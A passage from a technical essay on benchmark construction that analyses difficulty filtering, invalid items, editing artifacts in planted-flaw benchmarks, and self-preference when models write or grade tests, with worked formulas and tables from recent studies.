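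recall on kept flaws = p_T − φ √( p_T(1 − p_T) · p_F / (1 − p_F) ).

This filter keeps exactly the flaws that a confirmation filter with the same model would discard. In the earlier example, there are 400 of these flaws. A verifier with a true recall of 60% finds 40% of them if its errors have a correlation of 0.34 with the filter's, and 28% if the correlation is 0.53, as it is for the same model under another prompt. The filter's own model would therefore need a true recall of almost 70% to find 40% of them.

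A stronger filtering model makes this bias worse. If the model finds 80% of the flaws, the two scores fall to about 27% and 8%. The bias of a confirmation filter, by contrast, shrinks as the validator gets stronger.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the choice of filtering model matters. It used 18 language models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and four sets of questions about language and common sense. The filter trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the questions, then removes any question that most of the classifiers answer correctly. Filtering with a stronger model generally lowered the scores of all the models tested. On one set, which asks whether one sentence implies another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none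 scored above 45% after one of the strongest models had filtered it.

The ranking of the verifiers also changed with the filtering model, and verifiers built on the same base model as the filter did much worse. Some of the change in ranking may be noise, because with the strongest filters most scores on that set fell between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few questions can change a model's rank.

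*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, contains no planted flaws but went through a similar filter. A question reached human review only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all answered it incorrectly, though one lucky correct answer was allowed on multiple-choice questions. These four models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam, and Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design". Grok 2, which wasn't used in the filter, scored only 3.0%. That is consistent with a filter that mainly selects for general difficulty, though Grok 2 may have been a weaker model.

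The filtering models scored above zero because a model doesn't give the same answer every time. This effect can be large. In the earlier example, where a model finds 90% of the easy flaws and 30% of the hard ones, a second run will find 37.5% of the flaws that the first run missed.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that filtering can also stop a benchmark from testing abilities that the task requires but the filtering model already has. If the filtering model always notices when an experiment tunes a system on its test data, the benchmark will contain few such flaws, and a verifier that never notices them will lose few points. Data leakage accounts for 2.8% of the flaws in Tampered ML. The filter may have removed other leakage flaws, or the inserter may rarely have chosen that kind.

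*DRBENCHER* (2026) presents a benchmark of research questions that the model gpt-oss-120b both generates and filters, and concludes that the choice of filtering model affects only how hard the benchmark is. It repeated the filtering with a weaker model, Llama 4 Maverick, which also failed 78.8% of the questions that had survived the original filter. But this percentage means little without Llama's failure rate on all the candidate questions. If Llama fails 79% of all candidates, it would also fail about 79% of the survivors even if the two models' errors were unrelated. Scoring the same verifiers on both versions of the benchmark would be a more direct check.

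Ebadian and colleagues don't name the models that filtered Tampered ML, even in the appendix that lists the models used for the other stages and gates. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 all solved the same 963 of the 1,858 items left after filtering, in both orders. A filter that dropped whatever these three solved would have removed those items, so either the filtering panel included another model or the filter used separate runs. These results don't show whether Opus 4.6 was on the panel, so its low score can't be attributed to the filter.

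### Why invalid items accumulate

An item is invalid if the edit didn't make the text wrong. Suppose that 5% of candidates are invalid, and that the filtering model misses all of these and 20% of the valid ones. By Bayes' rule,

invalid share of kept items = 0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%.

In a pool of 1,000 candidates, the filter would keep all 50 invalid items and 190 of the 950 valid ones. A better filtering model would leave fewer valid items alongside the invalid ones.

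| Valid flaws that the filtering model misses | Valid items kept | Invalid items kept | Invalid share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 5% | 48 | 50 | 51% |

Filtering with several models can raise the share of invalid flaws further. If two models each miss 20% of the valid flaws and the builder keeps only the flaws that both miss, the invalid share rises to 57% when the models' errors are uncorrelated. When the errors have a correlation of 0.34, the share is 36%, because both models miss more of the same valid flaws.

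The same concentration appears when people check the items that models fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. The problems came from a subset of SWE-bench in which three experts had checked every problem before release. At least six engineers reviewed each problem in the audit, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one case, the tests rejected any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned.

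Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole subset is invalid. The 82 faulty problems in OpenAI's audit alone make up 16% of the 500, so the two groups probably applied different standards. Even against that 16%, faulty problems were 3.6 times as common among o3's failures as in the whole subset. The true ratio may be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

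In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) collected 23,250 questions from 18 tests of how well models understand images. Twelve models all failed 695 of them, and a manual check found that 27.8% of these were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key or a scoring problem. The researchers later removed questions that models could answer without the image or that nearly all models solved, and confirmed defects in 1,569 (18%) of the 8,831 that remained.

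The assumption that models miss every invalid item is too strong. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model used its knowledge of the software's release notes, which mentioned a detail missing from the problem description. A verifier can also earn credit on an invalid item by guessing or by making the same mistake as the inserter.

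It matters whether people check the items before or after the filter. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, started with 68,214 manually verified questions and kept 3,466 that four models all failed. If just 1% of the original pool had wrong answers and all of those questions survived the filter, they would make up a fifth of the benchmark. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark about architecture, put the human check after the filter. It started with 2,200 generated questions, and people reviewed the 1,013 that at most half of four models had answered correctly. It treated the 147 that no model got right as possibly hard, ambiguous or invalid.

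### The human audit of Tampered ML

Ebadian and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on how validity varies with difficulty in a planted-flaw benchmark. They had 92 people with graduate-level training in machine learning review 210 items. An annotation company recruited 83 of these reviewers, who reviewed 100 items. The other nine, who were late-stage doctoral students or PhD graduates, reviewed the remaining 110.

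One reviewer checked each item in two stages. The reviewer first saw both designs in random order, with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one or marked the comparison as unclear. The reviewer then learned which design was the original and what the intended flaw was, and judged the item valid, ambiguous or invalid. A valid item had to contain a real flaw that made the altered design clearly worse.

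The sample deliberately included many items that strong models had failed. Ebadian and colleagues sorted the items by how many of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7) had chosen the original design in both orders.

| Top models that were right | Items in the benchmark | Items reviewed | Judged valid | Estimated valid items in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 52 (66%) | 191 |
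| One | 229 | 43 | 32 (74%) | 170 |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 352 |
| Three | 963 | 41 | 38 (93%) | 893 |
| Total | 1,858 | 210 | 166 (79%) | 1,606 |

The raw figure of 79% understates the benchmark's validity because hard items are overrepresented in the sample. Post-stratification corrects for this by weighting each group by its size in the full benchmark:

(290 × 52/79 + 229 × 32/43 + 376 × 44/47 + 963 × 38/41) / 1,858 ≈ 86%.

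The 95% confidence interval runs from 81% to 91%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the largest group, where 41 reviewed items represent 963.

By this estimate, about 252 of the 1,858 items are therefore not valid. All three top models failed about 39% of these, but only 12% of the valid items. That is about three times the rate for valid items, compared with five times in the worked example. The ratio is lower partly because a verifier choosing between two designs can pick the official answer by luck.

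Of the 290 items that all three models failed, about 99 are probably not valid, so it would be wrong to treat all 290 as evidence of a shared blind spot. A verifier that solved every valid item and guessed on the rest would score about 90% in both orders. Opus 5 scored 77.9%, so it may be about 12 points below the practical maximum rather than 22. The audit also found 3 invalid or ambiguous items among the 41 that all three models had solved. On such items, a model earns credit for agreeing with the inserter when the human reviewer did not.

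Reviewers gave 27 verdicts of "ambiguous" and 17 of "invalid." In most of these cases, they agreed that the edit had changed the method but did not agree that it had made the experiment clearly worse. One reviewer wrote, "I think both are valid choices, and probably both should be reported." One would expect this kind of mistake from a pipeline whose gates check whether the experiment changed but rely on the inserter's plan for whether it got worse.

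The 86% may be too high, because reviewers gave their verdict after reading the official explanation. Before seeing it, they had chosen the original design in 123 cases and the altered one in 73, and had found 14 unclear. After reading it, they judged 46 of those 73 items valid. Perhaps these flaws were subtle and reviewers noticed them only with the explanation's help, or perhaps they accepted a weak case because of it. On items that all three models had failed, the blind choices were nearly even, with 40 for the original design and 34 for the altered one. Each item had only one reviewer, so we can't tell from the audit how often a second expert would have disagreed.

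The estimate also assumes that the reviewed items in each group represent the rest of that group. Only 128 of the 210 came from the final benchmark. The others came from a wider pool of papers that Ebadian and colleagues chose to match the reviewers' expertise.

### Humanity's Last Exam before and after repair

HLE shows how invalid questions can affect scores on a benchmark that its builders filtered against leading models. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that the models would fail, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. If only 3% of the attempts had a wrong official answer and the models were marked wrong on all of them, these would make up about 16% of the questions under review. A contributor with a wrong answer would also have seen good models apparently fail, and could have concluded that the question was suitably hard.

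Graduate-level reviewers then checked the questions, but they weren't expected to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of audits and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts reviewed each question and its answer, several models attempted it eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions without changes. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable, and internal experts chose or combined these corrections to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain. More than 668 of the original answers may have been correct, because some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect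 scores.

One wrong answer in the original answer key concerned speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the target accepts a proposal when both are the same model. The key's answer was less than 100% of the time, because of small numerical differences between computer operations. In theory the rate is exactly 100%, so a model was marked wrong for giving the theoretically correct answer.

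Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The table below includes the seven models for which they give detailed scores. Its last two columns cover only questions where the repair changed the problem or the answer.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
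| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Scores rose by 8 to 12 percentage points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the repaired questions. Comparing the two gains suggests that the repaired questions make up roughly a quarter of the text-only set. The overall ranking stayed the same except that one tie was broken, but on the repaired questions GPT-5.2 moved from third to first.

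All seven models scored higher on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole. Many of these questions therefore seem to have passed the original filter because they were faulty, not because they were unusually hard. None of these models was in the filtering panel, so the faulty questions also lowered the scores of models that the filter had not targeted.

However, models also suggested corrections and checked the results, so some new answers may agree with models more often than they should, which would exaggerate the gains. Human experts made the final decisions, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of correcting errors from any such bias.

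### Whether a hard benchmark needs the filter

The usual defence of difficulty filters is that a new benchmark without one can be saturated on the day it appears. Phan and colleagues built HLE because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a widely used exam. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that as models improve, the items that distinguish the best ones are increasingly those near the limit of their abilities. But it points out that an item too hard for every model doesn't distinguish between them. These arguments support dropping items that all models solve, but not keeping only items that they all fail.

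Dropping easy items also widens the gaps between verifiers' scores without adding information. Suppose verifier A finds 950 of 1,000 flaws, verifier B finds 930, and both find the same 900. Without those 900, A scores 50% and B scores 30%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 20, but A still leads by the same 20 flaws, so the evidence that A is better is no stronger. The main benefit is the saving in computing time, which can be large. Running one mid-sized model on all the questions in MMGist's original pool took 775 GPU-hours.

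A mild filter can deliver much of that saving with little change to the overall ranking. Yuan and colleagues removed a question only if 12 models from five companies averaged above 90% accuracy on it. Together with their other filters, this cut the number of questions by 69% and lowered the average score by 20.3%, while the ranking of 27 models had a correlation of 0.98 with the original. However, those models ranged from very small to among the strongest available, and such wide gaps in ability make a high correlation easier to achieve, so the order of the top few could still change.

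Harder source material is an alternative to filtering, but scores can still rise quickly and many of the tasks may be broken. OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, which uses longer and more realistic programming tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

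Builders who do filter can report scores on both the filtered and unfiltered sets. The filtered score measures how well verifiers perform on the flaws that the filtering models missed. The unfiltered set does not penalize verifiers for resembling those models, and a smaller share of its items are invalid. If two verifiers rank in a different order on the two sets, the filter may be responsible. For Tampered ML, the unfiltered set would be all the items that passed the gates.

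If running the full set is too expensive, a builder can keep a random sample of the discarded items and weight it to represent all of them. In the example with 1,000 flaws, the builder would keep the 400 that the filtering model missed and sample 100 of the 600 it found. A verifier with an error correlation of 0.34 would find about 40% of the missed flaws and 74% of the sampled ones. Weighting these rates by 0.4 and 0.6 recovers the verifier's true recall of 60% with half as many items. Sampling only 100 flaws adds a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, which a larger sample would reduce.

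## Traces of editing that give planted flaws away

A verifier can sometimes find a planted flaw without understanding it, because the edit left a trace. A feature like this, which reveals an item's label on its own, is called an artifact. A verifier's score on a benchmark with artifacts depends partly on how well it recognises editing.

When a model inserts a flaw into a paper, the phrases it tends to use may stand out from the researchers' writing. It may lengthen the passage with a clause that makes the flaw plausible, or give an exact figure where the original was vague. It may also insert flaws more often in certain places, such as the end of the methods section, or leave a sentence elsewhere that contradicts the edit. Spotting contradictions is a legitimate part of reviewing, but a contradiction alone doesn't show which of the two passages is unsound.

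Artifacts usually raise scores, but they can also lower them. Ebadian and colleagues found that models sometimes preferred the flawed design in Tampered ML because it looked more specific. If an inserter tends to add detail when it plants a flaw, a verifier that mistakes detail for rigour will score lower than it would on equally serious flaws without the added detail.

Tampered ML has a gate against wording that gives the altered design away, but a validator that examines one item at a time can catch an odd sentence and miss a pattern across items. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) points out that artifacts are visible only across a whole dataset. For example, an exact number of training runs looks normal in a single flawed design, and becomes a clue only if flawed designs state one more often than sound designs do.

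### How much a surface feature can reveal

The size of such a clue has an exact limit. Take any surface feature, and let P₀(*x*) and P₁(*x*) be the shares of sound and flawed items for which it has the value *x*. The total variation between the two distributions is

TV(P₀, P₁) = ½ · sum over all *x* of |P₁(*x*) − P₀(*x*)|.

It is 0 if the feature has the same distribution in both groups and 1 if the groups have no value in common. A detector that uses only this feature can reach a balanced accuracy of at most

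½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁),

where balanced accuracy is the average of the recall and the share of sound items that the detector correctly passes.

Suppose that 50% of flawed passages contain an exact number and 30% of sound ones do. The number is either present or absent, so TV = ½(|0.5 − 0.3| + |0.5 − 0.7|) = 0.2, and the limit is 60%. A detector reaches this limit by flagging every passage that contains an exact number. It catches 50% of the flawed passages and correctly passes 70% of the sound ones, for an average of 60%.

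*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives a short proof of the limit, which it describes as a classical result. If a detector flags a set *A* of feature values, its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½(P₁(*A*) − P₀(*A*)). The difference P₁(*A*) − P₀(*A*) is largest when *A* contains exactly the values that are more common among flawed items, and it then equals the total variation.

The limit also means that if a simple program reaches a balanced accuracy of 75% from word counts, the total variation of those counts must be at least 0.5. A program's failure doesn't show that the total variation is low, since a better program might succeed with the same counts.

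Total variation can't be zero for the whole text, because then nobody could find the flaws. A good benchmark keeps it low for surface features while leaving enough evidence for a reader who understands the text to find them.

### Answers that appear in the prompt

Sometimes the artifact comes from how a benchmark presents its items. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined 22 methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements by a model. Many of these methods look for signs of error in the model's internal activity. Four of the study's six datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt.

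Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that measures only how similar the two answers' wording is. Without access to the model, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of these datasets. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen flawed item higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example with exact numbers, only the flawed passage contains a number 35% of the time, and the two passages tie 50% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

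The detector DRIFT scored 0.96 on the standard version of HaluEval but only 0.62 when a model wrote its own answers. Some of that drop may instead come from the model's own mistakes being harder to detect than the ones in the dataset. On RAGTruth, where models also answer freely and experts label the results, nearly every method was close to chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all of them scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results table lists one at 0.78 and one at 0.39.

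The artifact doesn't explain all of these failures, since many of the methods were already near chance on HaluEval. Not every method failed without it. DRIFT and an older method, SAPLMA, both reached 0.91 on HaluBench, another dataset of freely written answers, where the wording baseline scored 0.77.

The wording baseline needs both answers, so a builder can prevent it from working by showing only one. Traces that the inserter leaves in the flawed text are harder to remove, and builders can use several tests to look for them.

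### Shallow classifiers

A shallow classifier predicts the label from simple features such as word counts. The builder trains it on some items and tests it on items made from other source texts. If the classifier does well, the benchmark contains a cue that takes little understanding to use.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) applied this test to Who&When Pro, a benchmark of logs from AI agents (models that carry out a task in many steps). The pipeline makes the agent commit an error at one step, and the verifier has to identify that step. In one log, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. The verifier should have to compare the two steps to recognise this error.

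Xu and Gao trained a classifier that scores each step from its words alone, so it can't compare steps. It found the error in all 311 logs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95% of 3,276 logs of another agent, smolagents. GPT-4.1 found 59% of the ALFAgent errors. The classifier gave its largest weights to common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

The ALFAgent logs contain a second cue. The pipeline produces an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. The steps after it contain no written reasoning, so choosing the last step that has any finds the error in 310 of the 311 logs.

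A cue in the data matters only if verifiers use it. To test whether they do, Xu and Gao had another model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps after the error. This moves the point where the reasoning stops but leaves the error where it was. They tested ordinary models and small ones they had trained on labelled ALFAgent logs.

| Verifier | Accuracy on original logs | Points lost after the change |
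|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Word classifier | 100% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the labels (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 30.9 and 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the labels (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |

Only the specially trained models depended much on where the reasoning stopped, and they scored about 41 points above GPT-4.1 on the original logs. So an artifact that doesn't inflate a general-purpose verifier's score can still make a verifier trained on items from the same pipeline look excellent.

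A successful classifier may also have learned to recognise the mistakes themselves. Xu and Gao acknowledge that the text of an ALFAgent error step may state the mistake plainly. Their better evidence comes from AFTraj, a benchmark with both injected errors and errors that agents made on their own. On 468 of its logs, they compared a classifier that uses the words of each step with one that uses only its structure, such as position and length. The word classifier was more accurate than the structural one on injected errors (64% against 45%), but not on natural ones (58% against 63%). This suggests that injection leaves a trace in the wording, though the injected mistakes may also have been more blatant.

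Position can be a cue even when nobody has edited the text. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Many of the agents had given up, and by convention such a failure is labeled at the step where the agent stopped. The rule's accuracy fell to near chance on failures where rerunning the actions confirmed which step was responsible. They recommend reporting how far a verifier exceeds the best rule that ignores the content. For example, if always naming the last step scores 75%, a verifier that scores 80% would be reported as 5 points better.

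When a shallow classifier scores no better than chance, the features it used carry no strong, simple cue. A larger model could still pick up a subtler cue, and a classifier trained on a few hundred items may miss even a simple cue if it is rare.

### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a model tested on an item without the information needed to solve it properly, and unlike a shallow classifier, it can be a powerful model. In the FLAWS example about collusion rings, the altered formula is wrong only in light of the rest of the paper, so a model given only the formula shouldn't be able to identify it as the flawed one.

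The method became well known through natural language inference, the sentence task in Kohli's study. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) applied it to the SNLI dataset in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To create SNLI, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three sentences for each, one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. A simple classifier given only the workers' sentences chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

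The workers had taken shortcuts. They often contradicted a caption by using words like "nobody" or saying that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. The sentences they wrote to follow from a caption tended to be short and general, with "animal" in place of "dog". Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose example turned two dogs in a field into animals outdoors. The best inference model that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93% on the items that the simple classifier had solved and 73% on the rest.

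Models leave stronger traces than those workers did. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4 and two open models almost the same instructions as the workers and had them rewrite part of SNLI. A classifier that saw only the new sentences was right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the human-written ones. GPT-4 repeated itself heavily, using "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in the 133,629 training items it wrote. The three models are old and their output was not filtered, so current pipelines may do better.

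Deleting the items that a partial-input baseline solves doesn't reliably fix the problem. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every contradiction that contains "no". The word then appears mostly in the other two classes and becomes a new clue.

A dataset can also pass the test and still be easy to cheat. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one code word in the caption and another in the sentence. Each code word appears equally often with every label, so its total variation is zero, but the two together identify the label exactly. In real data, they gave a classifier the sentence plus the last noun of the caption, which people would find useless, and it solved 15% of the items that could not be solved from the sentence alone. A pass therefore rules out only cheating that uses the part of the input the baseline received.

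### Sign tests on paired items

When every flawed item has a sound original, the builder can compare the two. A sign test counts how often the flawed version has more of some feature, such as words or exact numbers, and checks whether the count is consistent with chance.

Comparing each sound design with its flawed version can reveal artifacts that comparing the two groups would miss. Suppose experiment designs average 1,050 words with a standard deviation of 200, and every edit that plants a flaw adds five words. If lengths are normally distributed, the total variation distance between the length distributions of sound and flawed designs is only about 0.01, so length is almost useless for judging a single design. But a verifier that sees both versions could identify the sound one every time by choosing the shorter.

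Xu found an artifact with this test after two frontier models had missed it. The benchmark in *The Oversight Gap* is about AI services that might leak one customer's data to another. Each of its 40 scenarios had a value belonging to the customer and a value belonging to someone else, and a reader who saw only one of them was supposed to have no way of knowing whose it was. Two frontier models independently certified all 40 scenarios as sound. However, 28 of the pairs had values that could be ranked, and in 25 of these the other person's value was larger, later or of a higher tier. If the direction were random, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

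2 × (3,276 + 378 + 28 + 1) / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.000027,

where the four numbers in brackets count the ways to get 25, 26, 27 or 28 pairs in one direction.

The bias affected the results. Models that received the customer's true value seemed to detect leaks with 90% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to 68% on a corrected benchmark because they had partly relied on the size of the number. Two other findings also failed. The two certifying models may have been right to judge each scenario plausible, since the bias was visible only across scenarios. Their agreement added little because both had the same limitation.

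Xu repaired the benchmark by drawing two values from a pool of interchangeable ones and assigning them by coin toss, which makes the total variation exactly zero. Builders can't do this with planted flaws, because a coin toss can't determine which of two experiments is sound. They can still use the sign test to find the inserter's tendencies and change its instructions.

A pass shows only that the chosen feature has no strong tendency. With 28 pairs and the usual 5% threshold, the test has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a feature that points the same way in 65% of pairs. The 1,858 pairs in Tampered ML are enough to detect much weaker tendencies. A failure also needs interpretation, because some flaws inherently change the text. Removing a control group from an experiment, for instance, usually shortens the description.

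### Flaws from an unseen inserter

If a trained verifier relies on the habits of the model that inserted the flaws, its score should fall on flaws that another model inserted. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on detectors of false statements in peer reviews, and the average detection score shifted by only 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Such a result makes it unlikely that the detector depends on one model's quirks, but different models can share quirks. Proebsting and Poliak found that classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones. Even the classifier trained on human-written sentences was right more often on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on human ones (72%). An inserter from another company may therefore leave many of the same traces.

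The new inserter also usually works within the old pipeline. In the ALFAgent logs, the reasoning stops after the error because of how the pipeline resumes the agent, so replacing only the model that writes the error might leave that cue intact. A stricter test would also change the instructions and the insertion procedure.

### Control edits

The most direct way to test whether a verifier is responding to planted flaws or to signs of editing is to edit sound passages too. For each flawed item, the model that planted the flaw also rewrites the same passage of the original without adding a flaw, changing about as many words. A verifier that responds to the flaw should treat the harmless rewrite like the original, while one that responds to editing will flag both the harmless rewrite and the flawed version.

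If a verifier flags 60% of flawed items, 10% of untouched originals and 35% of harmless rewrites, its balanced accuracy is 75% when measured against the originals but 62.5% against the rewrites. Half of its apparent advantage over guessing therefore came from recognising that someone had edited the text. In a pairwise test like Tampered ML, a verifier asked to choose between an original and its harmless rewrite should pick each about half the time. FLAWS would need both untouched papers and harmless rewrites for this comparison, because every paper in it contains a planted error.

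Xu and Gao tried the reverse, keeping the error and changing its wording. They had another model paraphrase the reasoning at the faulty step or, in a comparison set, at the step before it. Rewording the faulty step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, both within the margin of error, so neither model seems to depend on the exact phrasing. But the word classifier still found 273 of 285 errors after the paraphrase. Either some of the trace survived the rewording, or the classifier was responding to what the step claims.

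A control edit works only if it resembles the flawed edit in everything but the flaw. If flawed edits add new details and control edits only swap synonyms, a verifier could pass by reacting to new details. The inserter might also accidentally damage a passage when writing a control edit, or repair a weakness in the original. Someone has to check the rewrites for these changes, and a model from the inserter's family could miss the same damage the inserter missed.

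## Testing and grading with the model that wrote the flaws

GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted the flaws in FLAWS, took the test and helped grade the answers. Each overlap between these roles could distort scores differently, but researchers often call them all self-preference.

| Effect | Definition | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Item advantage | A model does better on test items it wrote than its ability warrants | Compare its standing on its own items with its standing on items by people or other models |
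| Grader favouritism | A grader gives its own answers more credit than they deserve | Compare its marks for its own answers with other graders' marks or a reliable answer key |
| Preference leakage | A grader favours a model that learned from the grader's output | Compare the marks that related and unrelated graders give the same trained model |

A benchmark can have one of these problems without the others. Tampered ML scores answers against a key, so no grader can favour any model, but a Claude model might still find flaws written by another Claude model easier to spot. A model that grades an exam written by people can favour its own answers, but the questions give it no advantage.

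### When a model writes and grades the same test

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google, measured both the item advantage and grader favouritism in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Their main test was translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little text for models to learn from. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations from 1 to 6.

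Xu and colleagues turned the grades into ranks, where 1 is best. Let θ(*i*, *o*) be the average rank of translator *i* on the benchmark that model *o* wrote and graded. Then

bias of model *i* = θ(*i*, *i*) − average of θ(*i*, *o*) over the other models *o*.

A negative bias means that a model ranks itself higher than the other models rank it.

| Translator | Rank on Gemini's benchmark | Rank on GPT's benchmark | Rank on Claude's benchmark | Bias |
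|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 | −0.55 |

Averaged over the four languages, every model ranked itself first. Someone choosing a translator would therefore get a different winner from each benchmark.

The formula exaggerates the bias because it compares the rank each model gives itself with the ranks it gets from rivals that also favour themselves. Suppose three equally good models each rank themselves first and order the other two at random. A neutral grader would give each model an average rank of 2, so the true bias is 1 − 2 = −1. But the rivals give each model an average rank of 2.5, so the formula gives 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Xu and colleagues accordingly describe their measure as relative.

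They also isolated the item advantage by keeping each model's texts but scoring the translations with MetricX-QE, an automatic measure of translation quality. To isolate favouritism, they had each model grade translations of texts written by people.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
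| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound, since every model was more biased when it both wrote and graded the texts than when it only wrote them. But Gemini and GPT were slightly more biased when they only graded than when they did both. The texts were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that grading contributes more to the bias than writing does. A benchmark that scores answers against a key avoids most of the bias from grading.

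The item advantage seems to come from repetitive writing. In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrase over and over, and Gemini was slightly more likely than the other models to remove the repetition when translating. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts with the 50 least varied. All three models had a smaller item advantage on the most varied texts, where Claude's disappeared.

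Models write much more varied text in English, so this cause should matter less for benchmarks built from English research papers. When the models translated from English into Bemba or Aymara, no bias was larger than 0.15 in either direction. But fluency may not remove the bias completely. In a second experiment, where the models wrote and graded questions for chatbots, GPT-4.1 had almost the same bias in English (−0.21) as in Bemba (−0.22).

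### Where the item advantage comes from

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the item advantage on questions with definite answers in *SILENCER*. Seven models each wrote one benchmark for mathematics and another for language understanding. To adjust for difficulty, the researchers divided a model's accuracy on each benchmark by the average accuracy of a set of reference models. They defined the bias as this ratio on the model's own benchmark minus the ratio on a human-written one. If a model scores 5% above the reference average on the human-written benchmark and 15% above it on its own, the bias is 0.10.

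The average bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues then tested three possible sources separately:

- **Familiar wording.** The model paraphrased human-written questions and then answered them.
- **Favourable topics.** The model's own questions stayed in the benchmark, but OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for a human annotator, reworded them and supplied the answers.
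- **Wrong answers in the key.** The model wrote the answer key for human-written questions.

| Source of the bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Favourable topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Total bias, measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

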